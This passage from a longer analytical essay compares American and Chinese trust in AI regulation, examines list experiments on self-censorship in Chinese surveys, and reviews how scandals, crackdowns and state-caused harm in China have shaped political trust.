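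Under the model, people will want regulation if they believe that AI companies would do more harm without rules than with badly enforced ones. They do not have to trust the government more than companies, and Americans on the whole do not. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, slightly fewer than doubted the government.

Party loyalty also explains much of the doubt about regulators. After Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025, Republicans and Democrats largely switched positions on whether to trust them. AP-NORC (2026) found the same reversal in trust in information from federal agencies.

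| Share who … | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, latest | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trust Washington always or most of the time (Bell; latest is 2025) | 11% | 26% | 35% | 9% |
| have at least moderate trust in federal agencies' information (AP-NORC; 2026) | 26% | 49% | 72% | 41% |
| have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew; 2026) | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
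| have little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew; 2026) | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Doubts based on party loyalty can disappear after an election, unlike doubts from a lifetime of bad experiences. China has no elections that change the party in power, so its polls would not show this kind of swing. But party loyalty cannot fully explain these doubts, because 61% of Republicans doubted a government that their own party controlled. The parties differ less on whether they want more regulation. Navigator found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans did.

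Many Americans would prefer regulators at some distance from politicians. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment they preferred governments to firms as rule-makers, but the study did not offer independent bodies as a choice. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside both government and the industry, 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the FDA, and 21% chose AI companies. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said that neither party could do a good job.

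## Do Chinese respondents say what they think?

In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6% of Chinese respondents said they had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government (Nicholson and Huang 2022, *Making the List*). Some were almost certainly censoring themselves. Researchers have tried to measure how many by asking in a way that hides each person's answer, and most estimates suggest that direct questions overstate trust by 4 to 30 percentage points.

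### How a list experiment works

In a list experiment, people say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Suppose a researcher divides 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500.

1. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking" and "I would like to live by the sea". On average, people agree with 2.10 of them.
2. The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth, "I trust the central government". On average, people agree with 2.80.
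3. Because chance decided who went into which group, both groups should like the harmless statements about equally. The extra 0.70 must come from the fifth statement, so about 70% of people agree with it.
4. The researcher also asks the question directly. If 90% then say they trust the government, the 20-point gap is the estimate of self-censorship.

Someone in the second group who answers "three" has not told anyone whether the government is one of the three.

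This protection makes the result much less precise. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move the estimate, is

√(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂),

where *n* is the number of people in each group and *s* is the standard deviation of their answers. If the standard deviations are 0.9 and 1.0, the standard error is √(0.81/500 + 1.00/500), or about 0.06. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so true trust could be anywhere from 58% to 82%. The 20-point gap could be as small as 8 points or as large as 32.

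A direct question gives a far more precise estimate than a list experiment. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that with 2,000 respondents a typical list experiment has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment gives the better estimate only if misreporting makes the direct answers wrong by more than 5.6 points in a sample of 1,000, or 3.9 points in a sample of 2,000.

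The list also doesn't protect people who agree with every statement or with none. Someone in the second group who agrees with nothing would have to answer "zero", which reveals that they distrust the government. They may say "one" instead, which makes the estimate of trust too high. This is called a floor effect. A ceiling effect is the same problem for people who agree with everything, and it matters when agreeing is the risky answer, as with "I would join a protest". To avoid both effects, researchers choose statements so that few people will agree with all or none of them. Nicholson and Huang, for example, asked how many of four groups people trusted: neighbours, colleagues or schoolmates, drug users and the police.

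A longer list hides each person's answer better, but it adds noise and makes counting harder. People who lose track may guess. Random guesses average 2.0 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five, so half of the guessers appear to trust the government, whatever they think. Suppose 90% of people trust it and nobody lies, but a fifth of them guess. The list experiment would then give an estimate of 82%, and the researcher would mistake the 8-point gap from the direct answers for self-censorship.

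### What the studies found

The political scientist Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in the Chinese part of the World Values Survey in 2012–13 and found hardly any exaggeration. Later studies found more. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments online and found gaps of 16 to 22 points between direct answers and the list estimates. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, reports the gaps in their published version as 24.5 to 26.5 points. Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) found a gap of 28 points for trust in national leaders. The commentator Hickel, summarizing this research in *Support for government in China*, puts trust after correction at 66% in Robinson and Tannenberg's study and 62% in Li, Shi and Zhu's.

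Truex also reports a study by Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), who asked about Xi Jinping by name. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, used a much larger sample to study trust in county officials.

| Study | Survey | Question | Asked directly | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | 2012–13, national, face to face | Trust in central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
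| Li and colleagues | 2015, national, face to face, 12,156 people; direct answers from a separate 2014 survey | Trust in county officials | 37.8% | 23.4% | 14 |
| Nicholson and Huang | 2018, online, 1,602 people | Trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 14 |
| Nicholson and Huang | The same | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5 |
| Nicholson and Huang | The same, without neutral answers | Support for ending the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37% | 23 |
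| Carter, Carter and Schick | 2020, two online surveys of about 2,000 people each | Support for Xi Jinping | About 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 |

The largest gap came from another question in the 2020 surveys. When asked directly, between 85% and 89% of people agreed that China's system of government was best for the country, but only a little over 50% did so in the list experiment. When the surveys directly asked people who would not protest why not, only 8% cited fear of the consequences, whereas the list experiment suggested that fear kept about 40% of people from protesting.

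The gap between trust in central and local government also shrinks. When asked directly, people trusted the central government more than local government by 18 points, but the difference was 10 points in Nicholson and Huang's list experiment. Part of the well-known preference for the central government seems to be caution about criticising it.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies asked about different things. In Nicholson and Huang's survey alone, the gap ranged from 5 points for local government to 23 points for the term limit, which China had abolished weeks before the interviews began. A question that names Xi is probably riskier to answer honestly than one about "the government".

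Nicholson and Huang suggest that the question also became more sensitive between Tang's survey and theirs, and that actual trust may have fallen somewhat. Tang's method could also have hidden some distrust. His interviewers sat with the respondents, and people in face-to-face surveys sometimes count the statements on their fingers. Some of his harmless statements were easy to check, such as whether the person went to a sports match every week, and an interviewer who knows the answers to the harmless statements can work out the answer to the sensitive one.

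Online surveys remove the interviewer, but they reach a different set of people, including many with high incomes, who have more to lose. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes exaggerated their trust in both levels of government, while those with low incomes did not. Online samples could therefore overstate self-censorship. But Carter, Carter and Schick matched their samples to the census by age, gender, income and province, and still found some of the largest gaps.

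Chance could account for some of the rest. If two studies each have a standard error of about 4 points, their results can differ by 11 points, the gap between 14 and 25, even when the true values are the same.

*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports a corrected average exaggeration of 14.2 points across 21 list experiments on support for authoritarian governments around the world. A gap of about that size is a reasonable working estimate for trust in China's central government. Truex thinks surveys almost certainly inflate support for the Party, but that its support is still broad. In his view, as of early 2025 no good, nationally representative survey had used a sound indirect method. Li and colleagues have since published results from a national list experiment, but only for county officials.

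Besides fear, politeness may lead some respondents to exaggerate their trust in the central government. Nicholson and Huang measured how much people adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. Those who do so most exaggerated their trust in the central government more than others did, but not their trust in local government. Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang's warning that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey like an exam and look for the standard answer.

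A list experiment can still miss distrust if people think the authorities can see everything they type. The low support for ending the term limit is somewhat reassuring, because it shows that people were willing to disagree with a major decision by the leadership when the list hid their answers.

People can also disagree with the leadership without wanting another system. For *Oppose Autocracy without Support for Democracy*, Jee and Zhang interviewed and surveyed people across China, asking indirectly about their preferences. According to Truex, about 42% opposed the present authoritarian system, but around half of them also rejected multiparty democracy. Someone who rejected both might dislike how China is governed and still want a strong state to control technology firms.

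### People who decline to answer

A cautious person can also say "don't know". Truex and his student Xiaoxiao Shen looked for this kind of self-censorship in the World Values Survey. They calculated how often people skipped questions about confidence in the government, democracy and human rights, then subtracted how often they skipped harmless ones, such as how satisfied they were with life. The subtraction accounts for people who skip questions because they find surveys confusing.

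In most authoritarian countries, people skipped political survey questions no more often than people in democracies. China was an exception, with some of the highest scores on this measure in the 2001, 2007 and 2012 surveys. Truex estimates that about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing what they think of the regime.

Missing answers can raise reported trust even if nobody lies. Suppose that out of 100 people, 81 trust the government, nine say they do not, and ten distrust it but decline to answer. A pollster who drops the ten will report 90% trust (81 out of 90) instead of 81%.

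Refusals and false answers seem to come from different people. Those who skipped political questions were more often women, older, rural, less educated or outside the Party. In the earlier studies that Li and colleagues compare, better-off people were less likely to refuse but more likely to give a false answer. One possible reason is that a farmer who declines to rate "democracy" may be unsure what the question means rather than afraid to answer. Online surveys about AI mostly reach young, urban and educated people, so their low refusal rates don't prove that respondents answer sincerely.

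### Self-censorship can distort explanations as well

Li and colleagues show that comparing groups' answers to direct questions is an unsafe way to find out what raises trust, because groups may not exaggerate their trust by the same amount. They examined whether people who received health insurance or a pension trusted county officials more. Recipients reported more trust in surveys that asked directly, but in the list experiment the estimated effects of these benefits were negative or close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

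One explanation is that people who receive a benefit feel they ought to sound grateful. A shopper who got a refund through a consumer association might feel the same way. If so, a survey that finds more trust among people the state has helped may be measuring politeness or caution.

Li and colleagues found that direct questions also inflated the effect on trust in research on the anti-corruption campaign. Their data do not support the growth explanation either, since people with higher household incomes trusted county officials less when the list hid their answers.

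These results are limited because the direct and indirect answers came from different surveys a year apart, although the comparison used only the 74 prefectures included in both. People might also credit Beijing, rather than the county, for a pension. The findings weaken the evidence that state benefits build trust in local officials, but they are less informative about whether stopping a dangerous product builds trust in a national regulator.

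### Are questions about AI as sensitive?

These list experiments all concerned leaders, officials, the government or the political system, and none covered AI. Respondents may be more frank about a chatbot than about Xi.

Blair and colleagues argue that people change an answer only if they have somebody in mind who might judge it, think that person could find it out, believe they know which answer that person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving another one. The Chinese state promotes AI, so respondents may know which answer it prefers when asked whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, but most probably don't expect to suffer for disagreeing. A question about whether current safeguards are sufficient comes closer to asking for a judgement on the government. Whether people trust the government to regulate AI is a question about political trust, and respondents have as much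 reason for caution as in the studies above.

Research elsewhere supports this distinction. *The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg, 2022) uses answers from more than 228,000 people in 37 African countries to compare respondents who thought the government had commissioned the survey with those who didn't. In Guinea in 2013, for example, 56% of those who thought the government was behind the survey said they trusted the president a lot, compared with 31% of the others. In democratic Ghana the difference was only 4 percentage points. An earlier version of the analysis, covering 36 countries, found no such difference on harmless, apolitical questions, even in the more autocratic countries. In a list experiment in Beijing, people were likewise more willing to reveal their true opinions about economic issues than about fundamental political ones.

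Chinese respondents may censor themselves about AI, but the AI polls show that they do so less than they do about Xi. In the 2020 surveys, more than 80% of the people who did not support Xi seem to have claimed that they did. If doubters had hidden their views about AI firms at that rate, at least 80% of respondents would have said that firms would protect their data, whatever they really believed. Only 73% said so. Many people in China also told Ipsos that AI made them nervous or would probably take their job.

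### Who is asking

Ipsos, Edelman and KPMG are foreign companies, and this could affect Chinese answers in either direction. Some people might speak more freely to an outsider than to an official. Others might worry about criticising China to foreigners, or want the country to look good. Many probably don't know who is asking. Truex describes a typical online survey in which respondents open a link on a phone, see a short notice about their rights, and answer questions without learning who the researchers are. He has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble for a survey answer, but respondents cannot be sure that they won't.

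The evidence on sponsorship within China is mildly reassuring. In some experiments, people did not give more politically correct answers when told that a survey was affiliated with the Communist Party. They may not have been afraid, or they may have already assumed that the Party might see any survey, so the label made no difference.

Promises of confidentiality may not help much. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, tested them in an online experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Reminding people that the government could monitor them reduced answers to sensitive questions by 3.3 points, while assuring them that encryption protected their answers had no detectable effect. The reminder reduced answers by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and by 0.9 points among others, perhaps because those who followed foreign media knew better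 which subjects were risky.

Officials can also influence a survey before anyone answers it. According to *What is Chinese public opinion?*, a Philippine pollster's column in the Inquirer, market research firms in China must submit their questionnaires for government inspection, and political questions may not pass. That might explain why Ipsos published no Chinese answers on AI in political advertising or national defence. If so, the questions most open to self-censorship are also the least likely to appear in the Chinese data, and the published answers are less likely to mislead than a full set would be.

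### Western respondents shade their answers too

Some Americans tell pollsters that they voted when they did not. In a 1952 election survey that Blair and colleagues cite, 74% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 63%. Some had probably forgotten, and others were embarrassed. The survey may also have reached more voters than non-voters. Across ten list experiments on voting, people overstated their turnout by an average of 7 percentage points, though the margin of error included zero. Most researchers expected people to hide their views on racial prejudice, but the list experiments found no clear sign that they did.

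In the West, people who adjust their answers usually fear embarrassment more than punishment. This could lead them to understate their trust in AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might tell a pollster that they distrust it because scepticism sounds more thoughtful among their friends. A Democrat might say they have no confidence in federal regulators to condemn the president. Such answers would make American trust look lower than it is and widen the measured gap with China. But nobody has measured this effect for AI, and on most subjects studied, the average distortion is below 10 points.

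### How much of the gap would survive

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. It reduces each of three Chinese figures from the AI polls by the largest amounts the political studies found: 28 points for trust in leaders, and about 35 for the view that China's system of government is best. It leaves the American answers unchanged.

| Question | China, stated | United States | Gap as reported | Gap after taking off 28 | Gap after taking off 35 |
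|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos, 2026) | 85% | 38% | 47 | 19 | 12 |
| Firms using AI will protect my data (Ipsos, 2026) | 73% | 34% | 39 | 11 | 4 |
| Trust in AI (Edelman, November 2025) | 87% | 32% | 55 | 27 | 20 |

China stays ahead on all three questions after these corrections, although its lead on data protection nearly disappears. The corrections are likely too large, because AI is probably a safer subject than the political system.

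Subtracting a fixed number of points can also correct too little, because the amount of exaggeration depends on how many people have something to hide, as Blair and colleagues point out. In Nicholson and Huang's study, about 23% of people did not trust the central government, and about 14% of the whole sample did not trust it but said they did. So roughly 59% of those who did not trust it hid their distrust. If Chinese respondents with doubts about AI hid them at the same rate, the true share who see more benefits than drawbacks would be about 64%, which is 26 points above the American figure. But the true share who trust firms with their data would be about 34%, the same as in the United States.

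Self-censorship alone therefore can't easily explain the gap on benefits, but the gap on data protection is less certain. Panel bias probably makes the Chinese public look more enthusiastic about AI than it is, so correcting for it would shrink both gaps further.

There is no published Chinese figure for trust in the government to regulate AI responsibly. If it were 81%, as in Singapore, subtracting 28 points would leave 53%, still 22 points above the American 31%. The same correction would eliminate the gap only if the Chinese figure were 59% or lower before correction.

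## Does harm followed by state action raise or lower trust?

The claim that state protection earned trust in China assumes that people trust a regulator more after it punishes those responsible for a scandal, but they could also trust it less for letting the scandal happen. Evidence from China supports both possibilities. Punishing wrongdoers seems to repair some trust, but harm that the state itself caused has led to distrust that lasted for decades.

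### Why theory allows either answer

Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 60% chance that the food regulator is diligent and a 40% chance that it is lax. She then hears of a scandal that ended in arrests. How her opinion should change depends on which kind of regulator is more likely to produce such news. Let *d* be the probability of a punished scandal under a diligent regulator and *l* the probability under a lax one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives her new belief that the regulator is diligent as

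0.6*d* / (0.6*d* + 0.4*l*).

If *d* is 0.3 and *l* is 0.2, her belief rises to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. If *d* is 0.2 and *l* is 0.3, it falls to 0.12/0.24, or 50%.

Either pair of numbers could be right, because a diligent regulator has fewer scandals but punishes a larger share of them. In the favourable case below, a diligent regulator has a scandal 37.5% of the time and punishes 80% of its scandals, while a lax one has a scandal 80% of the time and punishes 25%. In the unfavourable case, the diligent regulator has a scandal 25% of the time and again punishes 80%. The lax one has a scandal 60% of the time and punishes 50%, because even lax officials make arrests when the public is angry enough.

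| What the shopper learns | Belief that the regulator is diligent, favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 60% |
| There was a scandal | 41% | 38% |
| Officials punished it | 69% | 50% |
| Officials did not punish it | 16% | 20% |
| There was no scandal | 82% | 74% |

Punishment raises the shopper's trust from its low point in both cases, but she ends up more trusting than she began only in the favourable one. A pollster who starts asking after the scandal breaks will see trust recover in both cases, and may wrongly conclude that the whole episode helped the regulator. The shopper would trust the regulator most if there had been no scandal. But few people notice when a scandal is prevented, so officials may get more credit for arrests than for prevention.

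### Trust in Beijing and in local officials

The shopper's problem is harder in China because she must also decide which officials the news is about. The best long-term record of how people there rate different levels of government comes from surveys that Harvard's Ash Center designed and a Chinese polling firm carried out. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports eight rounds of face-to-face interviews between 2003 and 2016, with more than 31,000 people in cities and villages. The interviewers asked about satisfaction, which is related to trust but not the same. In *Long-term survey reveals Chinese satisfaction* (2020), Turiel said that the sample did not include migrants, who often have reason to complain about local services.

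The table shows the percentage of people who were fairly or very satisfied with each level of government.

| Level | 2003 | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 85.5 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 71.8 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| Township | 43.6 | 60.7 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 54.8 | 70.2 |
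| Central minus township | 42.5 | 31.6 | 34.4 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 22.9 |

People in China tend to trust the central government more than local officials, a difference known as the central–local trust gap. Americans usually rate local leaders above national ones. List experiments, which let people answer in secret, suggest that some of the Chinese gap reflects caution about criticising Beijing, but a gap remains even then.

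The melamine scandal broke between the 2007 and 2009 survey rounds, and satisfaction with the central government rose by 3.6 points between them. The scandal may not have contributed to the rise, since China also hosted the Olympics and launched a huge economic stimulus in 2008. But given the rise, it probably did no lasting damage to the central government's general standing. Meanwhile, parents were paying extra for foreign formula, so people could approve of the central government without relying on its food inspectors.

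In *Political Trust in China*, the political scientist Lianjiang Li (2025) divides trust in "the Center", meaning the Party's top leadership, into two beliefs. The first is that the leaders want to serve the people, which Li calls commitment, and the second is that they can make local officials obey them, which Li calls capacity. Someone who holds only the first belief has "partial trust".

Farmers' taxes show how partial trust can arise. From 1987 to 2003 the Party leadership kept calling for lower charges on farmers, and a 1991 regulation gave farmers the right to refuse illegal ones, but local governments went on collecting them. Li argues that the leadership's repeated promises helped convince villagers that Beijing was on their side, but its repeated failure to enforce them made villagers doubt its power.

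Li applied the idea to Asian Barometer survey data, using trust in the central government as a proxy for commitment and trust in local government as a proxy for capacity. In 2019, 98% of the 4,941 Chinese respondents trusted the central government at least somewhat, and 83% said the same of local government. Li used these answers to class 29% of respondents as having total trust, 25% as having partial trust, 37% as sceptical and 10% as totally distrustful.

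Those labels are severe, given that the "sceptics" gave the central government an average of 5 on a six-point scale, meaning they trusted it "a lot". Li discounts such answers on the grounds that people in China tend to understate their doubts about senior officials. *Reassessing Trust in the Central Government*, an earlier article by Li, also argues that trust in Beijing is weaker than it appears in surveys. In the five national surveys it covers, between one-third and two-thirds of respondents trusted the central government more than local government. Li sees political trust in China as closer to a hope than to an enforceable expectation, because people cannot withdraw it in a free election.

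If Li is right, a food scandal followed by arrests could leave people believing that the central government means well but doubting that it can prevent another.

### After scandals and crackdowns

Corruption is the best-documented Chinese case of wrongdoing followed by punishment. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou after a signalling failure, killing 40 people, and many internet users blamed official incompetence and corruption. Scandals at the Chinese Red Cross and the central bank came to light the same summer. In an Ash Center survey two months after the crash, 35.4% of people considered local officials clean, down from 42.7% in 2009.

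Xi then began the largest anti-corruption campaign of China's reform era. The authorities arrested more than 120 senior figures and over 100,000 lower-ranking officials. The share who considered local officials clean rose to 44.2% in 2015 and 65.3% in 2016, far above its level before the scandals. This resembles the shopper's favourable case, in which punishment raises trust more than exposure lowered it.

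Cunningham and colleagues show that opinion improved during the campaign, but they don't establish that the campaign caused the improvement. Satisfaction with county and township governments fell by nine points between 2011 and 2015, while satisfaction with the central government held steady. Years of news about arrests may at first have made local officials look worse. Township satisfaction then rose by 15 points in the 14 months to March 2016, so quickly that differences between the two samples may account for some of the rise.

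Yuhua Wang and Bruce Dickson found the opposite in a study with a stronger design. They compared surveys from before and during Xi's campaign. Support for the central Party fell in places with more investigations relative to places with fewer, apparently because people learned how corrupt officials were. The comparison supports a causal claim if opinion would otherwise have moved in parallel everywhere. It also contradicts the simplest reading of Tsai's experiments, in which people preferred invented leaders who punished wrongdoing. Unlike these experiments, a real investigation also reveals crimes that people had not known about.

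Li's results suggest why both findings could hold. In the 2015 and 2019 Asian Barometer surveys, people who rated the government's fight against corruption more highly were more trusting. Each step up the four-point scale went with roughly twice the odds of total rather than partial trust. Trust may depend on whether people think the campaign is working rather than on how many arrests they hear about.

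This is a correlation, as Li acknowledges, and people who already trust the government will tend to rate its campaigns highly. Li also concludes that anti-corruption work builds belief in Beijing's capacity but not in its commitment. This conclusion results partly from the method. Li uses trust in local government to measure belief in Beijing's capacity, so anyone who thinks local officials have become less corrupt will almost automatically appear to have more faith in that capacity. Other studies that Li cites concluded the opposite, that satisfaction with the campaign strengthens belief in Beijing's commitment and raises doubts about its capacity.

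Evidence on food is thinner and mostly indirect. The economists Jie Bai, Ludovica Gazze and Yukun Wang studied Chinese dairy exports after the melamine scandal. Sales by firms with contaminated products collapsed, and firms with clean products also lost heavily. Firms that Chinese government inspectors had cleared did no better than firms they had not inspected, so foreign buyers apparently put little trust in the inspections. The economists claim that the scandal caused the fall in trade, but importers abroad may have known less than Chinese shoppers about the government's response. Within China, food safety was still a concern eight years later. In a separate Ash Center survey in June 2016, 19% of people named it the most serious environmental problem, second to air pollution.

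A crisis can also raise trust in government in any country. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Breakthrough Research Shows Growing Public Satisfaction with Chinese Government* reports that trust in the Chinese government rose between February and May 2020, after it brought the first Covid-19 outbreaks under control. Trust in Canada's government rose similarly. People may rally to any government that seems to be coping. If so, the Chinese increase is weak evidence of how China in particular treats those who cause harm.

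### Answered complaints

People may learn more about the state from their own complaints than from a distant scandal. In each round of the Ash Center survey from 2004 on, about 15% of people said they had dealt with local officials in the previous year. Among them, the share who said officials had completely resolved their problem rose from 19.3% in 2004 to 55.9% in 2016, and the share satisfied with the outcome rose from 31.7% to 75.1%.

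These contacts were probably too few to explain the rise in approval on their own. Satisfaction with township governments rose by 14.3 points between 2004 and 2016. If everyone who was satisfied with an outcome also became satisfied with the township government, an increase of 43.4 points among 15% of the population would raise the national figure by about 6.5 points (0.15 × 43.4). Good experiences could account for more of the rise if people remembered them for years or told their neighbours, but most of it could equally have come from better services. For example, villagers' medical insurance coverage rose from 32% in 2005 to 82.8% in 2011.

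Many complaints now go through 12345, a phone line for local government services. People call it about anything from broken heating to a shop that refuses a refund. Since 2019 Beijing's city government has ranked its districts and neighbourhoods by how quickly they respond, how many problems they solve and how satisfied callers are. By the city's own figures, the share of problems solved rose from 53% in early 2019 to about 94% in 2022, and satisfaction rose from 65% to about 95%.

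Such figures measure callers' satisfaction with a service, and officials have an incentive to press callers for a good rating. They also leave out people who never call, and people who expect no help are the least likely to call. If a survey finds more trust among people who complained, that trust may therefore have led them to complain rather than resulted from complaining. Li finds that people with partial trust in Beijing are more likely to join a collective petition, presumably because they believe that the leaders would help if they knew about the problem.

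Complaining can also weaken that belief. Li (2008) found that Chinese villagers who had taken a petition to Beijing trusted the central government less. Many petitioners get no remedy there, and local authorities sometimes send people to bring them home. This too is an association, but the hopeful theory of complaints also implies that failed complaints would lower trust, since people who appeal to the centre and fail can no longer blame only the township.

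People are also more likely to complain when the damage is personal. In the June 2016 survey, 17.9% of people who thought air pollution had harmed their own or their family's health had complained about it, compared with 6.3% of others. Harm from apps is often hidden, so it may lead to fewer complaints.

### Harm that the state caused

Between 1958 and 1961, about 30 million people died in a famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly and farm collectively. Most scholars mainly blame the state's seizure of grain, but for decades the government blamed drought. *Historical Traumas and the Roots of Political Distrust* (Chen and Yang, 2015) uses the government's explanation to study how survivors assigned blame.

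If survivors reasoned like the shopper, hunger should have damaged their trust most where the weather had been normal. In a severe drought people may go hungry even under a good government, so hunger there is weaker evidence against officials. Chen and Yang compared rural people who remembered starving for more than a week with others of the same age, across provinces where drought had been unusual to differing degrees. In a 2012 survey, both groups rated their trust in local officials from 0 to 10.

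Famine survivors who had starved were less trusting half a century later. They lost 0.64 points more trust where drought had been least unusual than where it had been most unusual. This gap is about three times the difference in trust between Party members and other people. Children whose fathers had starved showed the same pattern, although they had not lived through the famine. Survivors who thought their present local government was doing well had not recovered the lost trust.

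The design supports a causal reading, because people who starved in drier and wetter provinces were similar in the other characteristics Chen and Yang could measure. It cannot show whether people blamed the central government, because Chen and Yang considered a question about it too sensitive to ask. In the interviews for *State Repression and Selective Expression*, villagers who talked about the famine also spoke mainly of local officials, perhaps because local officials took their grain or because they are safer to criticise.

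Central leaders lost trust over the Cultural Revolution, the decade of purges that Mao launched in 1966. Wang's *The Political Legacy of Violence During China's Cultural Revolution* combined local records of deaths between 1966 and 1971 with a national survey from 2008. Among people who still lived where they had grown up, one more death per 1,000 residents was associated with 0.26 points less trust in central leaders on a four-point scale. One death per 1,000 is a large difference, since the average in the places surveyed was 0.57.

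The main doubt is whether the violent places were already different before the violence. The estimated effect depends heavily on Wang's adjustments for local and personal characteristics, and is only 0.09 points without them. As a check, Wang compared places by their distance from sulphur mines. Gunpowder needs sulphur, so weapons factories were probably near these mines, and the army guarded the factories and kept order around them. This comparison gave an effect of 0.34 points, similar to the adjusted estimate. The result supports a causal claim if living near a mine affects trust today only through the violence that the army prevented there.

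People who had moved to the violent places as adults showed little effect, which suggests that memories mattered more than poor local government. Younger people who often discussed politics with their families were more affected than those who did not. Censorship had kept the subject out of public discussion, but parents could still pass on their distrust at home.

The Cultural Revolution is also a case of harm followed by punishment. The authorities arrested four of its leading figures within weeks of Mao's death in 1976 and later put them on trial, and in 1981 the Party officially condemned the whole movement. The distrust was still measurable in 2008, so punishing these leaders did not erase it. It might have been greater without the trials, but Wang's comparison cannot test this.

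The central government seems to lose less trust when the harm looks local. According to *Land Takings and Political Trust in Rural China* (2013), trust in local authorities is lower where officials take villagers' land for development, but trust in the central government is largely the same. This association may not be causal, because villages where officials take land may have had worse governments to begin with. Even harm ordered by the central government does not always reduce trust in it. The urban teenagers whom Mao sent to the countryside became less critical of the national government. People may find it harder to blame a village official for deaths in their own community than for hardship on a farm.

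### Lost savings and red health codes

None of these studies asked about AI or a technology regulator. Two scandals over digital services come closer to the subject, although arrests and protests are actions and don't measure how much people trusted the state.

Peer-to-peer lending platforms let people lend their savings to strangers online, often for several times the interest banks paid. Chinese leaders praised internet finance in the early 2010s, and regulators left the platforms largely alone until 2015. One platform, Ezubao, advertised on state television while inventing most of the projects it claimed to fund. It took more than 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people before police closed it, and in 2017 a court sentenced its founder to life in prison.

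Stricter rules then revealed that many other platforms could not repay their customers, and hundreds failed in 2018. That August, investors travelled to Beijing to protest at the banking regulator, and police bused many of them away. The industry had about 5,000 platforms at its peak, and by November 2020 the regulator had closed all that remained. Its chairman said in summer 2020 that investors were still owed more than 800 billion yuan.

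The episode includes the harm, publicity and severe punishment that the claim about earned trust requires. But an investor who lost her savings could reasonably see thousands of failures as strong evidence of lax regulation, and a founder's life sentence did not return her money. Someone who had never invested might remember that the state shut down a dishonest industry. The two could draw opposite conclusions about whether to trust the government with the next financial app.

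In April 2022, four small rural banks in Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Many had deposited the money online from other provinces. In June, some of them set out for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand it back. Officials used the Covid-19 health code system against them, turning the codes on their phones red although they had no known contact with the virus. A red code barred its holder from public transport and most buildings and could lead to quarantine.

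After an outcry online, the city's Party discipline body found that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors. It punished five officials, removing the most senior from his posts. The National Health Commission said that local governments must never change a code for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. In July, when depositors protested again in Zhengzhou, unidentified men in plain clothes beat some of them and dragged them away. The next day, the authorities announced that they would begin repaying the smaller accounts.

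The depositors' behaviour fits the central–local trust gap. Some carried national flags, and a banner accused the Henan government of corruption and violence. They may have believed Beijing would help them, or have known that appealing to Beijing was the safest way to protest. The punishments gave them some reason to trust Beijing, but they had also learned that a local official could confine them without going to court, by turning their health codes red.

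## Is it trust in the regulator or satisfaction with the technology?

The Henan depositors knew that officials had turned their codes red. Most people who tell a pollster they welcome AI have had no such dealings with the state, and may just be thinking of a product that works. Surveys from 2018 and 2019 asked people in China about a technology and also about its uses or who should run it. The answers suggest that much of the enthusiasm comes from convenience, and that confidence in the central government shows mainly when people choose who should be in charge. People interviewed also expressed a good deal of resignation.

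### Social credit in 2018

In early 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 internet users in China about the social credit system. MERICS's *China’s social credit systems are highly popular* reports that 80% approved, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Half of all respondents approved strongly.

Most of them knew social credit as a commercial service. More than 80% used a company's scheme, most often Ant Group's Sesame Credit. Users with good scores could rent things without a deposit, check in to hotels faster and get better terms on loans. Only 7% knew they were in a scheme run by a local government. Although 43% lived in a place that had one, just 11% of those residents knew they were part of it. Much of the approval was therefore for commercial schemes that were more like a loyalty card than a state programme.

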